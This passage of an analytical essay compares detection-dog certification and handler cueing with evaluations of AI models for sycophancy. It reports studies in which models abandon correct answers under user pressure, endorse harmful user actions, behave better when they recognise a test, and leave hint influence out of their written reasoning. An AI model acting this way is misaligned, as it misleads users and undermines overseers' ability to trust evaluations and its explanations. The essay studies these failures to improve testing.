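In another 19.5% of conversations, the models changed their leading diagnosis to a third condition that nobody had proposed. A test that counted only adoptions of the patient's theory would therefore miss nearly half of the changes. In a control experiment, the patient expressed mild doubt without naming a disease, and the leading diagnosis changed in 65.0% of conversations, more often than with three of the four kinds of patient who named one. This means that much of the effect comes from the objection itself,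 which helps explain the changes to a third condition.

*Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) found much lower rates in 1.2 million trials with five models. The trials used 500 questions from US National Institutes of Health websites and a false claim for each. The models gave in 2.53% of the time when the user made the claim in the first message, and 6.99% of the time when the user made it after the model had answered correctly. The rates may be lower because these questions had settled answers and the user objected only once, whereas a diagnosis from a list of symptoms is often uncertain.

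Whether a model gave in depended more on the question than on the model. After a correct first answer, the odds of giving in were about 16 times the average for a question on which models were unusually likely to give in, and 5.6 times the average for an unusually compliant model. A developer could therefore score well on such a test by choosing questions on which models rarely give in.

The experiments disagree about whether a user's claimed expertise matters. Ping and colleagues found that, in follow-up challenges, the odds of a model giving in were 2.62 times as high for a supposed physician as for a layperson. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested seven older models of similar size, which agreed with a user's wrong opinion 63.7% of the time on average. Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert changed no model's rate by more than 4.4 percentage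 points. If the physician effect holds for the models that hospitals use, a doctor who mentions that she suspects a blood clot is more likely than a patient who does the same to have the model repeat that suspicion as if it were a second opinion.

### Lawyers, clients and plain disagreement

*Resistant to Lawyers, Defeated by Disagreement* describes 6,305 exchanges on 180 legal questions, including bar-exam problems and contract clauses. After the model answered, the user put pressure on it without offering any valid legal support. Models abandoned correct answers in 62.1% of cases. On four-option questions, in 49.6% of cases they adopted the wrong answer that the researchers had planted. The model that best resisted users claiming to be attorneys gave way on 70.7% of questions when the user simply disagreed. A certifying body that tested models only with appeals to authority would have ranked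 it among the safest.

Misleading documents can have a similar effect. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) found that as researchers added more false but authoritative-looking material, accuracy fell from 35.7% to 14.8% on legal questions and from 65.2% to 50.5% on medical questions. Larger models resisted this material less well, whereas in the diagnosis experiment the larger model in a family usually changed its answer less often. Both results may be right, because relying on a false document is a different weakness from giving in to a user, and a model that is better at using documents may also be easier to mislead with false ones.

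Neither experiment resembles most legal work, in which taking a side is part of the job. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) argues that a model asked to act as, say, a defence attorney risks selecting or omitting facts to suit that role. *DLawBench* (2026), a test based on simulated consultations, found that some models adopted a client's version of events or invented legal support for it. A lawyer who asks for the best argument for her client wants a one-sided answer, but if she asks whether the argument will succeed, she needs the unfavourable facts too. Counting reversed answers would not show that a summary of a burglary case had left out a phone record.

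### Advice about personal conflicts

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, examined personal advice, which often has no correct answer to check against. They gave 11 models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, a total of 11,587 messages and measured how often the replies explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user 39% of the time, and the models did so about 48 percentage points more often. The models also endorsed the writer in 51% of cases across 2,000 Reddit posts where the forum's readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. When users described harmful actions, such as lying or forging a signature, the models endorsed them 47% of the time.

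These rates leave out replies that took no clear position. For the general requests, a typical model's rate was based on only about 885 of its replies to 3,027 messages. The human rate on the Reddit posts is 0% because the researchers chose posts on which readers had condemned the writer. Any disagreement with those readers therefore counts as excessive approval, even if the model would have judged a stranger just as leniently. In an earlier version of the study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that the human answers probably reflect American norms.

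Another design does not need a human standard. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) uses 60 disputes over matters such as inheritance and child custody. Each dispute is presented with the user as one party and then as the other. If the model favours whichever side the user is on, the user's identity must be influencing its answer, regardless of who is right.

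The strongest part of the work by Cheng and colleagues is three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or one the researchers had modified to be less sycophantic. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Participants also trusted the sycophantic models more and were keener to use them again, so developers who train on users' ratings have a commercial reason not to fix the problem. The conversations were brief, and a researcher quoted in Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* has found that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer people use a model.

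### Whether newer models shift less

The diagnosis experiment tested nine models, including two that ordinary users were getting for free in late 2026, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. These two adopted the patient's wrong diagnoses least often. When the patient proposed a wrong diagnosis close to the correct one, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it in 10.7% of conversations, about a third of the average for all nine models, and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%, about half the average. Claude Sonnet 5 never adopted an invented disease, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 2.8% of conversations.

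The improvement is smaller on other measures. Under the same pressure, Claude Sonnet 5 changed its leading diagnosis in 29.5% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 41.5%, whether to the patient's suggestion or to another condition. Both lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy on the exam cases, no better than Qwen3.5-27B, a much smaller model that anyone can download. Manoranjan and colleagues switched off the models' extended reasoning, so the results may not apply when it is on. They also may not apply to the more powerful models that companies sell.

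Models can also differ in how they respond to a user's position. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) asked six models for advice on contested questions. On public policy, three adopted and amplified the user's position, one pushed its own, and two declined to give a verdict. The researchers could still identify the most compliant model's own position from its internal activity with 88% accuracy. They conclude that training determines how far a model follows its users. GPT-OSS-120B, one of the models that Ping and colleagues tested, gave in less than 1% of the time.

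The effect seems to have shrunk in the newest consumer models but not disappeared. It is unclear how much of the drop is due to progress over time, because the models in the diagnosis experiment also differed in size and maker. To measure the trend, researchers would have to give the same test to successive versions of one product. A certifying body would still have to test each model separately, because it cannot infer much about a particular model from the general finding that language models are sycophantic.

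### What a flip rate measures

Many of these experiments report a flip rate, the share of correct answers that a model abandons under pressure. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, point out that a flip depends on both how strongly the model favoured the correct answer beforehand and how far the pressure moved it. Suppose a model choosing between two answers gives the correct one a probability of 60%. A shift of 1.0 in log-odds towards the wrong answer lowers this to 36%, and the answer flips. If the model had started at 95%, the same shift would have left it at 87%, with no flip. The model is equally susceptible in both cases, but the flip rate would be 100% on questions like the first and zero on questions like the second.

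A model's flip rate can therefore fall because it has learned more medicine or law, even if it defers to users as much as ever. The model does better on the test questions, but the improvement may not last when a user brings a harder case. In the 56 models that De Marez and colleagues tested, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant made models more robust mainly by strengthening their initial preference for the truth. Users who endorsed a wrong answer flipped 17% of the models' answers when they sounded very unsure of it and 47% when they sounded very sure. When users mentioned being a child or a professor but endorsed no answer, fewer than 1% of answers flipped.

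It is sometimes rational for a model to change its answer when a user objects. If the answer has a 65% chance of being right, and users object to 60% of wrong answers but only 10% of right ones, then by Bayes' rule an objection lowers that chance to about 24%, so the model should reconsider. In an experiment where the user objects to every correct answer, the objection carries no information, but the model has no way to detect this. The experiment's designers would then count a sensible response to ordinary users as sycophancy. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose calling a shift sycophantic only if it makes the answer worse grounded, for example by leaving a false premise unexamined. A fair test would also include users whose objections are correct, and check that the model changes its answer for them. This criticism applies less to Guo and colleagues'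 test of declared accuracy, because the prompt stated how accurate the hint was.

Researchers usually use another language model to judge whether free-text answers are sycophantic. In *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026), one such judge labelled 6.67% of a set of replies sycophantic and another labelled 35.30% of the same replies. The two judges seem to have disagreed about vague replies that neither endorsed nor corrected a false claim. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of several generations of Google's Gemini models, found that a yes-or-no verdict caught 95.94% of the most severe cases but only 6.31% of those in the middle of a five-point scale. A certificate that stated a sycophancy rate would mean little unless it also named the judge and the threshold.

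Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) make a more basic objection in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*. Sycophancy means flattering somebody to win approval, but none of the studies they reviewed measured whether people perceived the answers as flattery. For tests without human participants, they suggest a more neutral term such as "agreeableness bias". The criticism of the word is fair, but a court or hospital mainly needs to know whether the user's expectation changed the answer, and people are poor judges of that. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated the sycophantic and non-sycophantic chatbots as equally objective, according to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*. The models' answers rarely stated outright that the user was right, and instead expressed approval in neutral, academic-sounding language.

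## Whether a certificate predicts performance outside the test

A certificate records how an assistant performed in a test, but a court or police force needs to know how it will perform in use. Judges who presume that a certified dog is reliable assume that its test result is a good guide to its performance in real searches. In 2025, researchers checked this assumption for explosives dogs by giving the same teams a certification test and a set of more realistic searches. The same check is harder to do on a language model, which may recognise the test and behave differently in it.

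### What Standard 092 requires

The pass marks in the earlier examples, finding 90% of targets and giving false alerts on no more than 10% of blanks, come from the AAFS Standards Board's *Standard for Training and Certification of Canine Detection of Explosives* (2021), usually known as Standard 092. SWGDOG's *Substance Detector Dogs*, an older guideline for drug dogs, has the same figures. They are based on specialists' views of what a competent team should achieve, and nobody had shown that teams which reach them work reliably in the field.

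The certificate covers a named team of one handler and one dog, and lasts up to a year. A handler who works two dogs must pass separately with each. An ordinary explosives team must search bags or parcels, rooms and vehicles, and pass at least one further test, such as a search of an aircraft or an open area. The official in charge must not routinely take part in the team's training. The handler does not know how many targets there are or where they are. To pass, the team must alert on at least 90% of the targets and have a false alert rate no higher than 10%.

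A short test measures a team only roughly. The searches must include six kinds of explosive, so there are at least six targets, and with fewer than ten targets a team has to find them all to reach 90%. If each find is independent of the others, a team that finds 90% of targets in the long run has only a 53% chance of finding all six. A weaker team that finds 75% has an 18% chance, and a 44% chance of doing it at least once in three attempts. After a failure, the standard requires the team to complete a corrective plan before trying again, but this reduces the problem only if the extra training works.

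At least one part of the test "should" be double-blind, but in standards of this kind "should" marks a recommendation, and requirements use "shall". A team can therefore earn the certificate with an assessor who always knows where the explosives are. *Methodological Considerations in Canine Olfactory Detection Research* warns that such an assessor can give strong cues to both the handler and the dog. Double-blind certification is feasible for at least some organisations. A project on wildlife trafficking, described in *Canine detection for biodiversity protection*, certified its dogs with double-blind tests in a transport terminal, warehouses and parcel rooms on three consecutive days.

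Even a fully double-blind test would not reproduce a handler's suspicion, because the handler has heard nothing about the owner of any bag or car. The standard requires handlers to learn about cognitive bias, but knowing about cues did not stop Pfungst from giving them. The standard also defines a handler error as an action or cue that causes the team to perform incorrectly, so a cue that leads the dog to the right place is not an error.

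### Finds count but unconfirmed alerts do not

Standard 092 limits how field records can supplement a certificate. Handlers must log their deployments. A confirmed find, such as a bomb, can count as evidence of the team's capability, but an unconfirmed alert must not count in judging its proficiency. The AAFS Standards Board reasons that nobody can tell in the field whether such an alert is false or a response to residual odour.

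That is a good reason not to treat every unconfirmed alert as an error. But leaving all of them out hides how often a team's alerts lead to a find. Suppose one team makes 50 alerts and another makes 400, and each has 40 finds. Under this rule their records look equally good, although 80% of the first team's alerts lead to a find and only 10% of the second's do. Finds also depend partly on where the handler chooses to search, as Lex's did. A better rule would count neither finds nor unconfirmed alerts as proof of proficiency, but would require a new test for any team whose alerts seldom lead to a find.

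Under the standard, unconfirmed alerts may still be relevant to an investigation or to testimony, so a court can ask about them. The test itself is stricter, because responses that nobody can confirm count towards the 10% limit.

### What drug-dog certificates require

The nearest equivalent for drug dogs is the AAFS Standards Board's *Standard for Training and Certification of Canine Detection of Illicit Drugs* (2025), a draft open for comment until 24 November 2025. Its certificate also covers a named team for a year, and it recommends but does not require one double-blind part. It is stricter about errors, allowing only one miss or false alert across all the required searches.

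The draft also deals better with what handlers expect. Standard 092 requires at least two targets in every search of bags or parcels, so a handler who knows the rules knows that there is something to find. The draft allows two, one or none. It also recommends that another certified team check the site beforehand, to show that the odour is where the testers put it and nowhere else. Such a check would have helped settle the argument about contamination in the church experiment. The draft's definition of double-blind is looser, because the assessor may know the answers if watching by video or from behind glass, and so unable to influence the team.

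The draft's foreword says that no validated training programmes exist, so the ones the draft describes are unvalidated. It also says that a dog's result alone is not enough to charge anyone.

Other certifiers' rules for drug dogs differ widely. WSCJTC's *Scoresheet for Narcotic Detection Dog Team Canine Performance Standards* (2024), from Washington State's police-training commission, requires a team to find seven of eight drug samples and deducts points for a false response. A test listed in O*NET OnLine's *Narcotic Detection K-9 Team Test* requires the dog to find everything and fails a team for a single false response. Certificates from the United States Police Canine Association (USPCA) run until the end of the following year, so one earned in April lasts 21 months.

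IPCA's *Standards Narcotic Certification* (2018) allows a team that misses one sample to try again the same day if the official decides that the handler, not the dog, was at fault. This makes sense if the certificate certifies the dog's sense of smell, but less sense if it certifies the team, because the same handler will be interpreting the dog's behavior at the roadside the next day.

### Fifty-six teams at three sites

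Karpinsky, Browning and colleagues (2025), in *Explosive detection canines in the field*, tested 56 working teams from police forces, government agencies and private companies. The two-day trials took place in an office building in the American Southwest, a university in the Southeast and a prison in the West. The teams did the searches that Standard 092 describes and worked through scenarios meant to resemble real deployments, such as screening people and searching piles of boxes. The researchers measured the results but did not try to establish how each team reached them.

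None of the 54 teams that completed at least one full day met the standard. The best team found 88% of the targets with a false alert rate of 6%, and would probably have passed 90% with one more find. Only seven others found more than 70%. Average results varied greatly between sites. The figures below exclude the odour recognition test, in which dogs sniff a line of boxes.

| Site | Standard tests: correct alerts | Standard tests: false alerts | Scenarios: correct alerts | Scenarios: false alerts |
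|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southwest | 38% | 6% | 45% | 7% |
| Southeast | 72% | 13% | 65% | 15% |
| West | 42% | 9% | 30% | 13% |

The pass marks do not measure how strong an alert is as evidence. The best team failed, but dividing its 88% detection rate by its 6% false alert rate gives a likelihood ratio of about 15, compared with 9 for a team that only just passes, so each of its alerts would have given a court stronger evidence. Similarly, the southwestern teams found far fewer explosives than the southeastern teams in the standard tests, but their alerts were slightly stronger evidence, with a ratio of about 6.3 against 5.5. Karpinsky and colleagues suggest that the southeastern teams were readier to call an alert. That may be the better policy in a bomb search, where a missed bomb can kill people and a false alert wastes time, but false alerts matter more when the legality of a search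 depends on the alert.

### Whether the test predicted the scenarios

Teams that did well in the standard tests generally did well in the scenarios too. The eight best teams found an average of 79% of targets in the standard tests and 86% in the scenarios, while the 15 weakest averaged 25% and 29%. Karpinsky and colleagues conclude that meeting the standard may predict success in real operations. If so, the standard is hard but useful, because it separates strong teams from weak ones.

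The evidence for that reading has gaps. No team passed, so the trial could not compare passing and failing teams. Each team encountered only four or five targets in the scenarios on average, too few to measure an individual team well. Two teams that found between 36% and 50% of targets in the standard tests found 100% and 80% in the scenarios. At the western site, the likelihood ratio fell from about 4.7 in the standard tests to 2.3 in the scenarios, so an alert in the more realistic setting provided about half as much evidence that a target was present.

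Both kinds of search were also single-blind. Two evaluators who knew the locations accompanied every team, and Karpinsky and colleagues acknowledge that these evaluators could have cued the handlers, who could then have cued the dogs. Such cues would usually help a team, so they are unlikely to explain why every team failed. But they could make the two sets of results look more alike than they should, because a handler who was good at reading evaluators would have done better in both kinds of search.

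The handlers still knew that the scenarios were tests. Sucher and colleagues interviewed participants at two of the sites, and one handler told them that real work could mean searching about 500 cars with no target in any of them. A team within the standard's 10% limit could falsely alert on 50 of those cars. Long runs of empty searches may also tire the dog and make the handler less attentive, and a two-day trial full of targets cannot measure either effect.

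A less favourable reading is that the scores partly measured how familiar the teams were with the test materials. Four of the six explosives are hard to obtain, and many teams may encounter them only once or twice a year. At the southwestern site, teams found one of the explosives 28% of the time on the first day and 74% on the second. In a search of parcels closed with tape, one of 20 teams found that explosive on the first day and eight of 12 did on the second. The teams that left before the second search may have differed from those that stayed, but a change this large suggests that practice helped. *Improving Explosive Detection Dog Performance in Sealed Parcel Searches* also found better results after less than a day of training, though its design could not rule out that repeating the search caused the improvement. But practice did not always help. At the western site, the success rate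 for one explosive fell from 92% one day to 35% the next.

FIU News' *New study reveals gaps in bomb sniffing dog training resources* reports that handlers often knew where the explosives were during training. A dog trained this way can learn to rely on its handler, as Clever Hans relied on his questioner, and will then do worse when the handler does not know where the explosives are. This may have contributed to the low scores, but the trial did not test whether it did.

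A test's setup can greatly change its result. *Investigation of the Impact of Extraneous Odours on the Detection Capability* tested experienced dogs under controlled temperature and humidity, and they made 12 false alerts and four misses in 1,172 runs. A court that relied on those figures would view explosives dogs very differently from one that relied on the three-site trial. Neither set of figures measures how often a particular team is right on patrol.

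### How many teams hold this certificate

In a survey that accompanied the trial, Sucher and colleagues received 102 responses from explosives-dog handlers, 62 of them complete. Certification was compulsory for 92%, but only 14% said their dog had passed a test under Standard 092, and 44% had never heard of the standard. The researchers recruited handlers through social media and dog associations, which probably reached people with more interest in standards than most handlers have. The share among all handlers could therefore be lower than 14%.

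Some handlers hold a certificate that none of the 54 teams in the trial could have earned. Those handlers may have had better teams. But certifying bodies have some freedom in how they arrange the searches, and a team tested on familiar ground with familiar explosives has an advantage. The same pass mark can therefore be much harder to reach with one certifier than with another.

Some organisations test again after certification. One handler said that the US Department of Defense follows a basic certification with an exercise in a realistic tactical situation every six months. These exercises directly test whether the certificate is still valid, and could include searches in which someone has given the handler a false reason for suspicion.

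### When a model recognises the test

Dogs can learn to recognise the smell of test materials. In the three-site trial, they gave the most false alerts to marker pens and anti-static bags, which trainers use to label and store explosives. Some handlers thought their dogs had alerted to unfamiliar containers because unusual objects in a training area had usually meant a reward. A dog that relies on such smells may do well in training and then miss a bomb that lacks them. Testers can detect this by putting out the same bags and containers without explosives, as Karpinsky and colleagues did.

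A language model can recognise a test from features such as an invented company name, suspiciously tidy evidence, or a question that resembles a published benchmark. In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI described this evaluation awareness in system cards, the reports developers publish about new models. Models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that a situation looked like a test. Independent evaluators, including Apollo Research, reported the same behaviour. A model may recognise a test without writing this in its reasoning, so counting such remarks can understate how often models recognise tests.

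Recognising a test distorts the result only if the model then behaves differently. To check whether this happens, developers have altered a model's internal activity to make it less likely to treat a scenario as a test. In some of these experiments the model then misbehaved more often, which suggests that its good behaviour had depended partly on recognising the test. The effects varied, and much of this work concerns deception and other serious misconduct, so it is uncertain how much recognising a test improves models' scores for sycophancy.

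Even a paired-prompt test can underestimate the effect of a user's expectations if the model recognises that it is being tested. In the invented burglary example, the detective's hope of charging Reed reduced the share of summaries that mentioned his phone record from 92% to 62%. Suppose that a model recognises 60% of an evaluator's requests as tests and ignores the detective's hope in those. The evaluator would measure a fall of 12 percentage points, although real detectives would see the full 30. Both versions of the request look equally artificial, so comparing them does not remove the error.

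This problem affects tests of sycophancy more than tests of ability. A dog cannot find a hidden explosive just because its handler knows that an official is watching, and a model cannot answer a hard medical question just because it has recognised an exam. But a sycophantic model may be able to give the right answer and still give the one the user wants, so recognising a test could be enough to make it answer correctly. Dog handlers may likewise take more care not to stop beside a suspicious bag when an assessor is present.

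Evaluators can make tests harder to recognize by building them from real requests, with the users' permission. They can also mix test requests with real ones and ask the model, in a separate session, to pick out the tests. If it does no better than chance, recognition is less likely to explain a good score. If it does better, the evaluator should treat a low sycophancy rate as a lower limit on the rate in real use.

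### Certifying the model without its users

Standard 092 certifies a dog with its handler because the dog's performance depends on the person working it. Developers and evaluators usually test a language model without the people who will use it. They write the questions themselves or have another model play the user, then report a score for the model alone.

That score can hide large differences between users. Two detectives in the same office, one who asks neutrally and one who says what answer they hope for, could get very different results from the same model. A test that scores only the model's text will also miss cases where a user misreads a careful answer.

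A police force could copy the rule for dogs by testing each detective together with the software. The detectives would work through case files with known answers, type their own requests and write down their conclusions. An assessor would then score both the conclusions and the model's replies. A hospital could do the same with its doctors. This would cost more than an automated test, but the number of people is manageable and most of them must already be trained.

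Nobody could do this for a public chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. A more practical certificate would specify the conditions it covers, such as neutral questions, a new session and no memory of earlier conversations. It would also report separate results for users who state a belief, object to an answer or mention what they hope to hear. Someone relying on an answer could then check which result applied to it, which a single average over all kinds of user would not allow.

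### Changes after the test

A dog team's ability changes with practice, age and illness, which is one reason to make its certificate expire. The AAFS Standards Board also requires at least 16 hours of training a month and periodic assessments during the year. But one handler complained to Sucher and colleagues that nobody makes teams keep training once they have passed. Agencies differ in how they apply and monitor the training requirement.

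An update can change a language model's behavior in a day. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, explaining that its usual tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good, but that it had not tested specifically for sycophancy before release. The product's name had not changed, so a certificate for the previous version would still have seemed to apply.

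The model is also only one part of the product. A developer may rewrite the hidden instructions sent with each request, add a memory of earlier conversations or connect the model to new documents, and any of these changes could affect how it responds to a user's expectation. A certificate should therefore identify the whole configuration. If any part changes, the certificate should be invalid until the new version passes the test.

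A developer can keep an exact copy of the certified version of an AI system, which, unlike a dog, will not tire, age or forget its training. A police force can insist on using that copy until a new version has passed. Software is also easier to retest. The dog trial took two full days at each site and needed large buildings and real explosives, whereas an evaluator can run thousands of paired prompts automatically after each update. The evaluator should keep some of those prompts secret and replace them regularly, because a developer who trains a model on the test questions can raise its score without making it less sycophantic.

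## Whether a record or an explanation can show that an answer was cued

A certificate describes an assistant's overall results, but a driver whose car police searched after a dog's alert needs evidence about that particular alert. Under *Harris* the defence may argue that the officer cued the dog, but this right is of little use unless the cue left some trace. For a dog, the evidence is usually a video and an expert's opinion of it. For a language model, it is a log of what the model received and wrote, which sometimes includes the model's explanation of its answer.

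### Bosco at the open window

*United States v. Heald* (Brooks, 2016) describes a sniff almost second by second. Police in Springdale, Arkansas, stopped Gregory Heald on a hot July afternoon in 2015, after he left a house that detectives were watching. Officer Edgar Hernandez, who was off duty, fetched his dog, Bosco, from his backyard. Bosco had previously worked only at night, and he was panting before he began. A patrol-car camera recorded the sniff, which took about ten minutes, with rests in the shade.

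Bosco's trained alert was to sit or lie down. On the video, Hernandez repeatedly led him past the same doors, jerked the leash and used his hand to show him where to sniff. Five times, Bosco put his paws on the car or jumped into it just after Hernandez had moved his hand to the same place. The last time, Hernandez flicked his hand through the open driver's window, and Bosco jumped in and sounded the horn. The officers then searched the car and found methamphetamine in the centre console.

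Two dog specialists testified, one for Heald and one who had trained both Bosco and Hernandez. Brooks excluded the evidence. He found too little evidence that Bosco had alerted at all, and he thought the jump would have been unreliable even if it was an alert. He gave about ten reasons, including possible unintentional cueing, the heat, the length of the sniff and changes in Hernandez's account, and wrote that none would have been enough alone. He accepted that Hernandez might have cued Bosco but did not find that Hernandez had done so.

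The video could hardly have settled whether Hernandez cued Bosco. Bosco ignored the car on some passes and reacted where Hernandez's hand went, which suggests cueing. But the dog once put his paws on the window opening when Hernandez had not motioned towards it. The drugs were also close to that window, so a dog following their smell might have gone there too.

The sound was more useful because it recorded what Hernandez thought before anyone had searched the car, when the drugs could not have influenced his opinion. Bosco had briefly lain down twice during the sniff, and Hernandez apparently told a colleague that this was not an alert. After the jump, Hernandez said he was "debating it", because Bosco was not supposed to jump into cars. Police forces could make such evidence routine by having handlers say on camera, before the search, whether the dog has alerted and what it did.

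Bosco had satisfactory training logs and a good field record, with drugs found after nine of his ten alerts. *Heald* shows that a defendant can overcome a good record with evidence about one sniff, at least when a camera was running and much else went wrong.

### Rulings that did not depend on seeing a cue

In *United States v. Jordan* (2020), body-camera footage was little help. The handler, Officer Moore, was not wearing his camera as he should have been, and a vehicle blocked much of the view from another officer's camera. Judge Waddoups, who had rejected Drago's alert three years earlier, instead examined how Moore had trained his dog, Tank. Techdirt's *Federal Court Says Every Drug Dog In Utah Is Unreliable* quotes the ruling at length.

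The defence expert, Mary Cablk, explained that a handler who knows how many drug samples there are will keep searching until the dog finds them all. In just over four months, Moore had run 27 exercises with drugs present and only one in an area without them. Waddoups found nothing on the video that an outsider could recognise as Tank's trained response. He concluded that Utah's training did not remove the risk of cueing, and that its certification test let handlers know how many samples to find. The programme's director denied that handlers knew the number, telling The Salt Lake Tribune (2020) that only the assessor did. Prosecutors had asked to drop the case after the hearing instead of submitting written arguments, so Waddoups ruled without a full reply from them.

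Like the Dutch Supreme Court in the scent line-up cases, Waddoups thought poor safeguards were reason enough to doubt the result, and he did not require Jordan to identify a gesture that had cued the dog. This approach helps defendants who have no good video, but it also casts doubt on dogs that may have responded only to drugs.

Courts that accept an alert even when the dog does not complete its trained response can reach the opposite result. An opinion from the Indiana Courts (2026) cites *McKinney v. State*, in which a dog briefly lowered his back legs but did not sit. The handler thought that slush on the road had put him off, and the court accepted her interpretation of his behaviour, which was based on her training.

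In a case described by the Animal Legal & Historical Center, a court rejected a claim of cueing. The defence expert argued that the handler, Dennard, knew which car police suspected and might have unconsciously cued her dog, Dingo. The court replied that Dennard had also run Dingo round a test car, where the dog did not alert, and that this reduced the chance of cueing.

Dingo's failure to alert at the test car shows that the dog did not alert at everything, but it is weak evidence against cueing. A handler who knows which car police suspect expects no alert at the other one, so a dog that responded only to her expectations would have behaved as Dingo did. The comparison would have been much stronger evidence if Dennard had not known which car was which.

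### What a camera cannot settle

Even a gesture caught on video can be ambiguous. NPR's *Courts have long seen K-9 dogs as impartial* (2023) describes a search of Alek Schott's pickup in Texas, in which police found no drugs. Body-camera footage that Schott obtained shows the handler's right hand moving just before the dog jumped up at the door. Andy Falco, a former police dog handler who testifies as an expert, recognised the palm's upward movement as a command to sit and saw no reason for it at that moment. Other trainers thought there could be an innocent explanation. Schott sued and, in his *Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment on Liability* (2025), filed in June, asked the court to decide liability without a trial.

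The absence of a gesture does not rule out the handler's influence either, because a dog can learn a movement from a prompt and later make it without one. In *United States v. Corbett* (S.D. W. Va. 2024), a state trooper testified that he had trained his dog, Kali, to jump up at cars by moving his hand upwards. After enough practice, Kali did it unprompted. Kali's alert was to sit, not to jump up, but a dog could learn a false alert in the same way. Video of the roadside sniff would then show a dog apparently working without prompts, and the problem might be visible only in the training records.

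### What a model's written reasoning leaves out

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps look like an explanation of the answer, which a dog cannot give. If a detective's hopes changed an AI summary, a lawyer might expect the chain of thought to mention them.

But the model generates this text as it does any other, choosing each word based on everything before it. The detective's request can therefore influence the final answer directly, through the model's internal calculations, even if no written step mentions it. The request can also influence which arguments the model writes down, so the model may produce a reasonable-looking case for the wanted answer that never mentions the request. Developers who reward only correct final answers don't specifically train the model to list everything that affected its answer.

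Researchers test this by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the model's reasoning mentions it. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a suggested answer could influence models without appearing in their explanations. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, extended this method to newer reasoning models. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that in that study, the hints that influenced Claude 3.7 Sonnet appeared in its reasoning only 25% of the time, compared with 39% for DeepSeek-R1. When further training taught models to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

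### Following a hint and mentioning it

For *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) ran 9,154 trials in December 2025 with 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each trial used a four-option exam question, and every hint pointed to a wrong option. In the main experiment, Mehta tested every model with three sets of instructions in separate trials. The ordinary instructions asked the model to think step by step, the second set added that researchers were monitoring its reasoning, and the third told it to look for hints and report them.

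With ordinary instructions, the models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials. Telling them about the monitoring raised this only to 21.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. When asked afterwards whether they had noticed a hint, they answered yes 99.4% of the time.

A smaller experiment compared seven kinds of hint. The sycophantic one was "A user who is usually correct believes the answer is B", with the letter varying. Models chose the hinted answer in 45.5% of these trials, more often than for any other kind, and mentioned the hint in 43.6%. These percentages do not show how often the models hid the hint's influence, although Mehta calls the result hidden influence. Both appear to be shares of all the sycophancy trials. With about 110 trials of each kind, that would be 50 answers that followed the hint and 48 that mentioned it. The 48 could include almost all of the 50, or none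 of them.

The models might also have chosen some of the wrong answers without a hint. These are probably a small part of the 45.5%, since the models chose the hinted option only 8.2% of the time with one other kind of hint. A more serious difficulty is that a user's belief is evidence when the user is "usually correct". A model that gives it some weight is not necessarily being sycophantic, although it should say so in its explanation.

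Asking the model to report hints is not a good remedy. When instructed to look for hints, models reported one in 85% to 100% of trials that contained a hint, depending on the experiment, but also in 68.2% of trials that did not. Such a report has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2 to 1.5, little better than an alert from Lex, the dog that alerted to 93% of cars. In another experiment, the instruction also increased how often models followed the hint, from 29.5% to 53.2% of trials, perhaps by drawing their attention to it.

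Mentioning a hint does not prove that it affected the answer, either. In the main experiment, models mentioned a hint in 2,780 trials but chose the hinted answer in 899 of those. Most of these mentions came from trials in which the model had been told to look for hints, but a model can mention a hint in order to reject it under any instructions. With ordinary instructions, GPT-5.2 mentioned hints in 2% of trials, compared with 48.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5.2 may have been less likely to disclose a hint's influence, or the hints may have influenced it less, leaving less to disclose.

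### The thinking text and the answer

Young counted only cases in which the hint had changed the answer, which gives a better measure of concealment. The experiment tested 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. When a sycophantic hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged the hint 53.9% of the time. Across all kinds of hint, the rate ranged from 39.7% for one model to 89.9% for another. The way a model was trained predicted its rate better than the model's size did.

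At that rate, a model's failure to mention a hint is weak evidence that the hint had no effect. Suppose an auditor starts with a 50% probability that a hint changed an answer. Suppose also that models omit a hint from their reasoning 80% of the time when it has no effect. They omit it about 46% of the time when it does have one, so finding no mention lowers the probability of an effect only to about 37%.

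What an auditor finds also depends on which text they read. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) took 10,506 cases from the same data in which the model had given the hinted wrong answer, and searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for words related to the hint. In 55.4% of cases these words appeared only in the reasoning, and in 11.8% they appeared in neither. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in its reasoning 93% of the time, but in none of its 819 final answers. A lawyer who sees only the final answer would miss most of these mentions.

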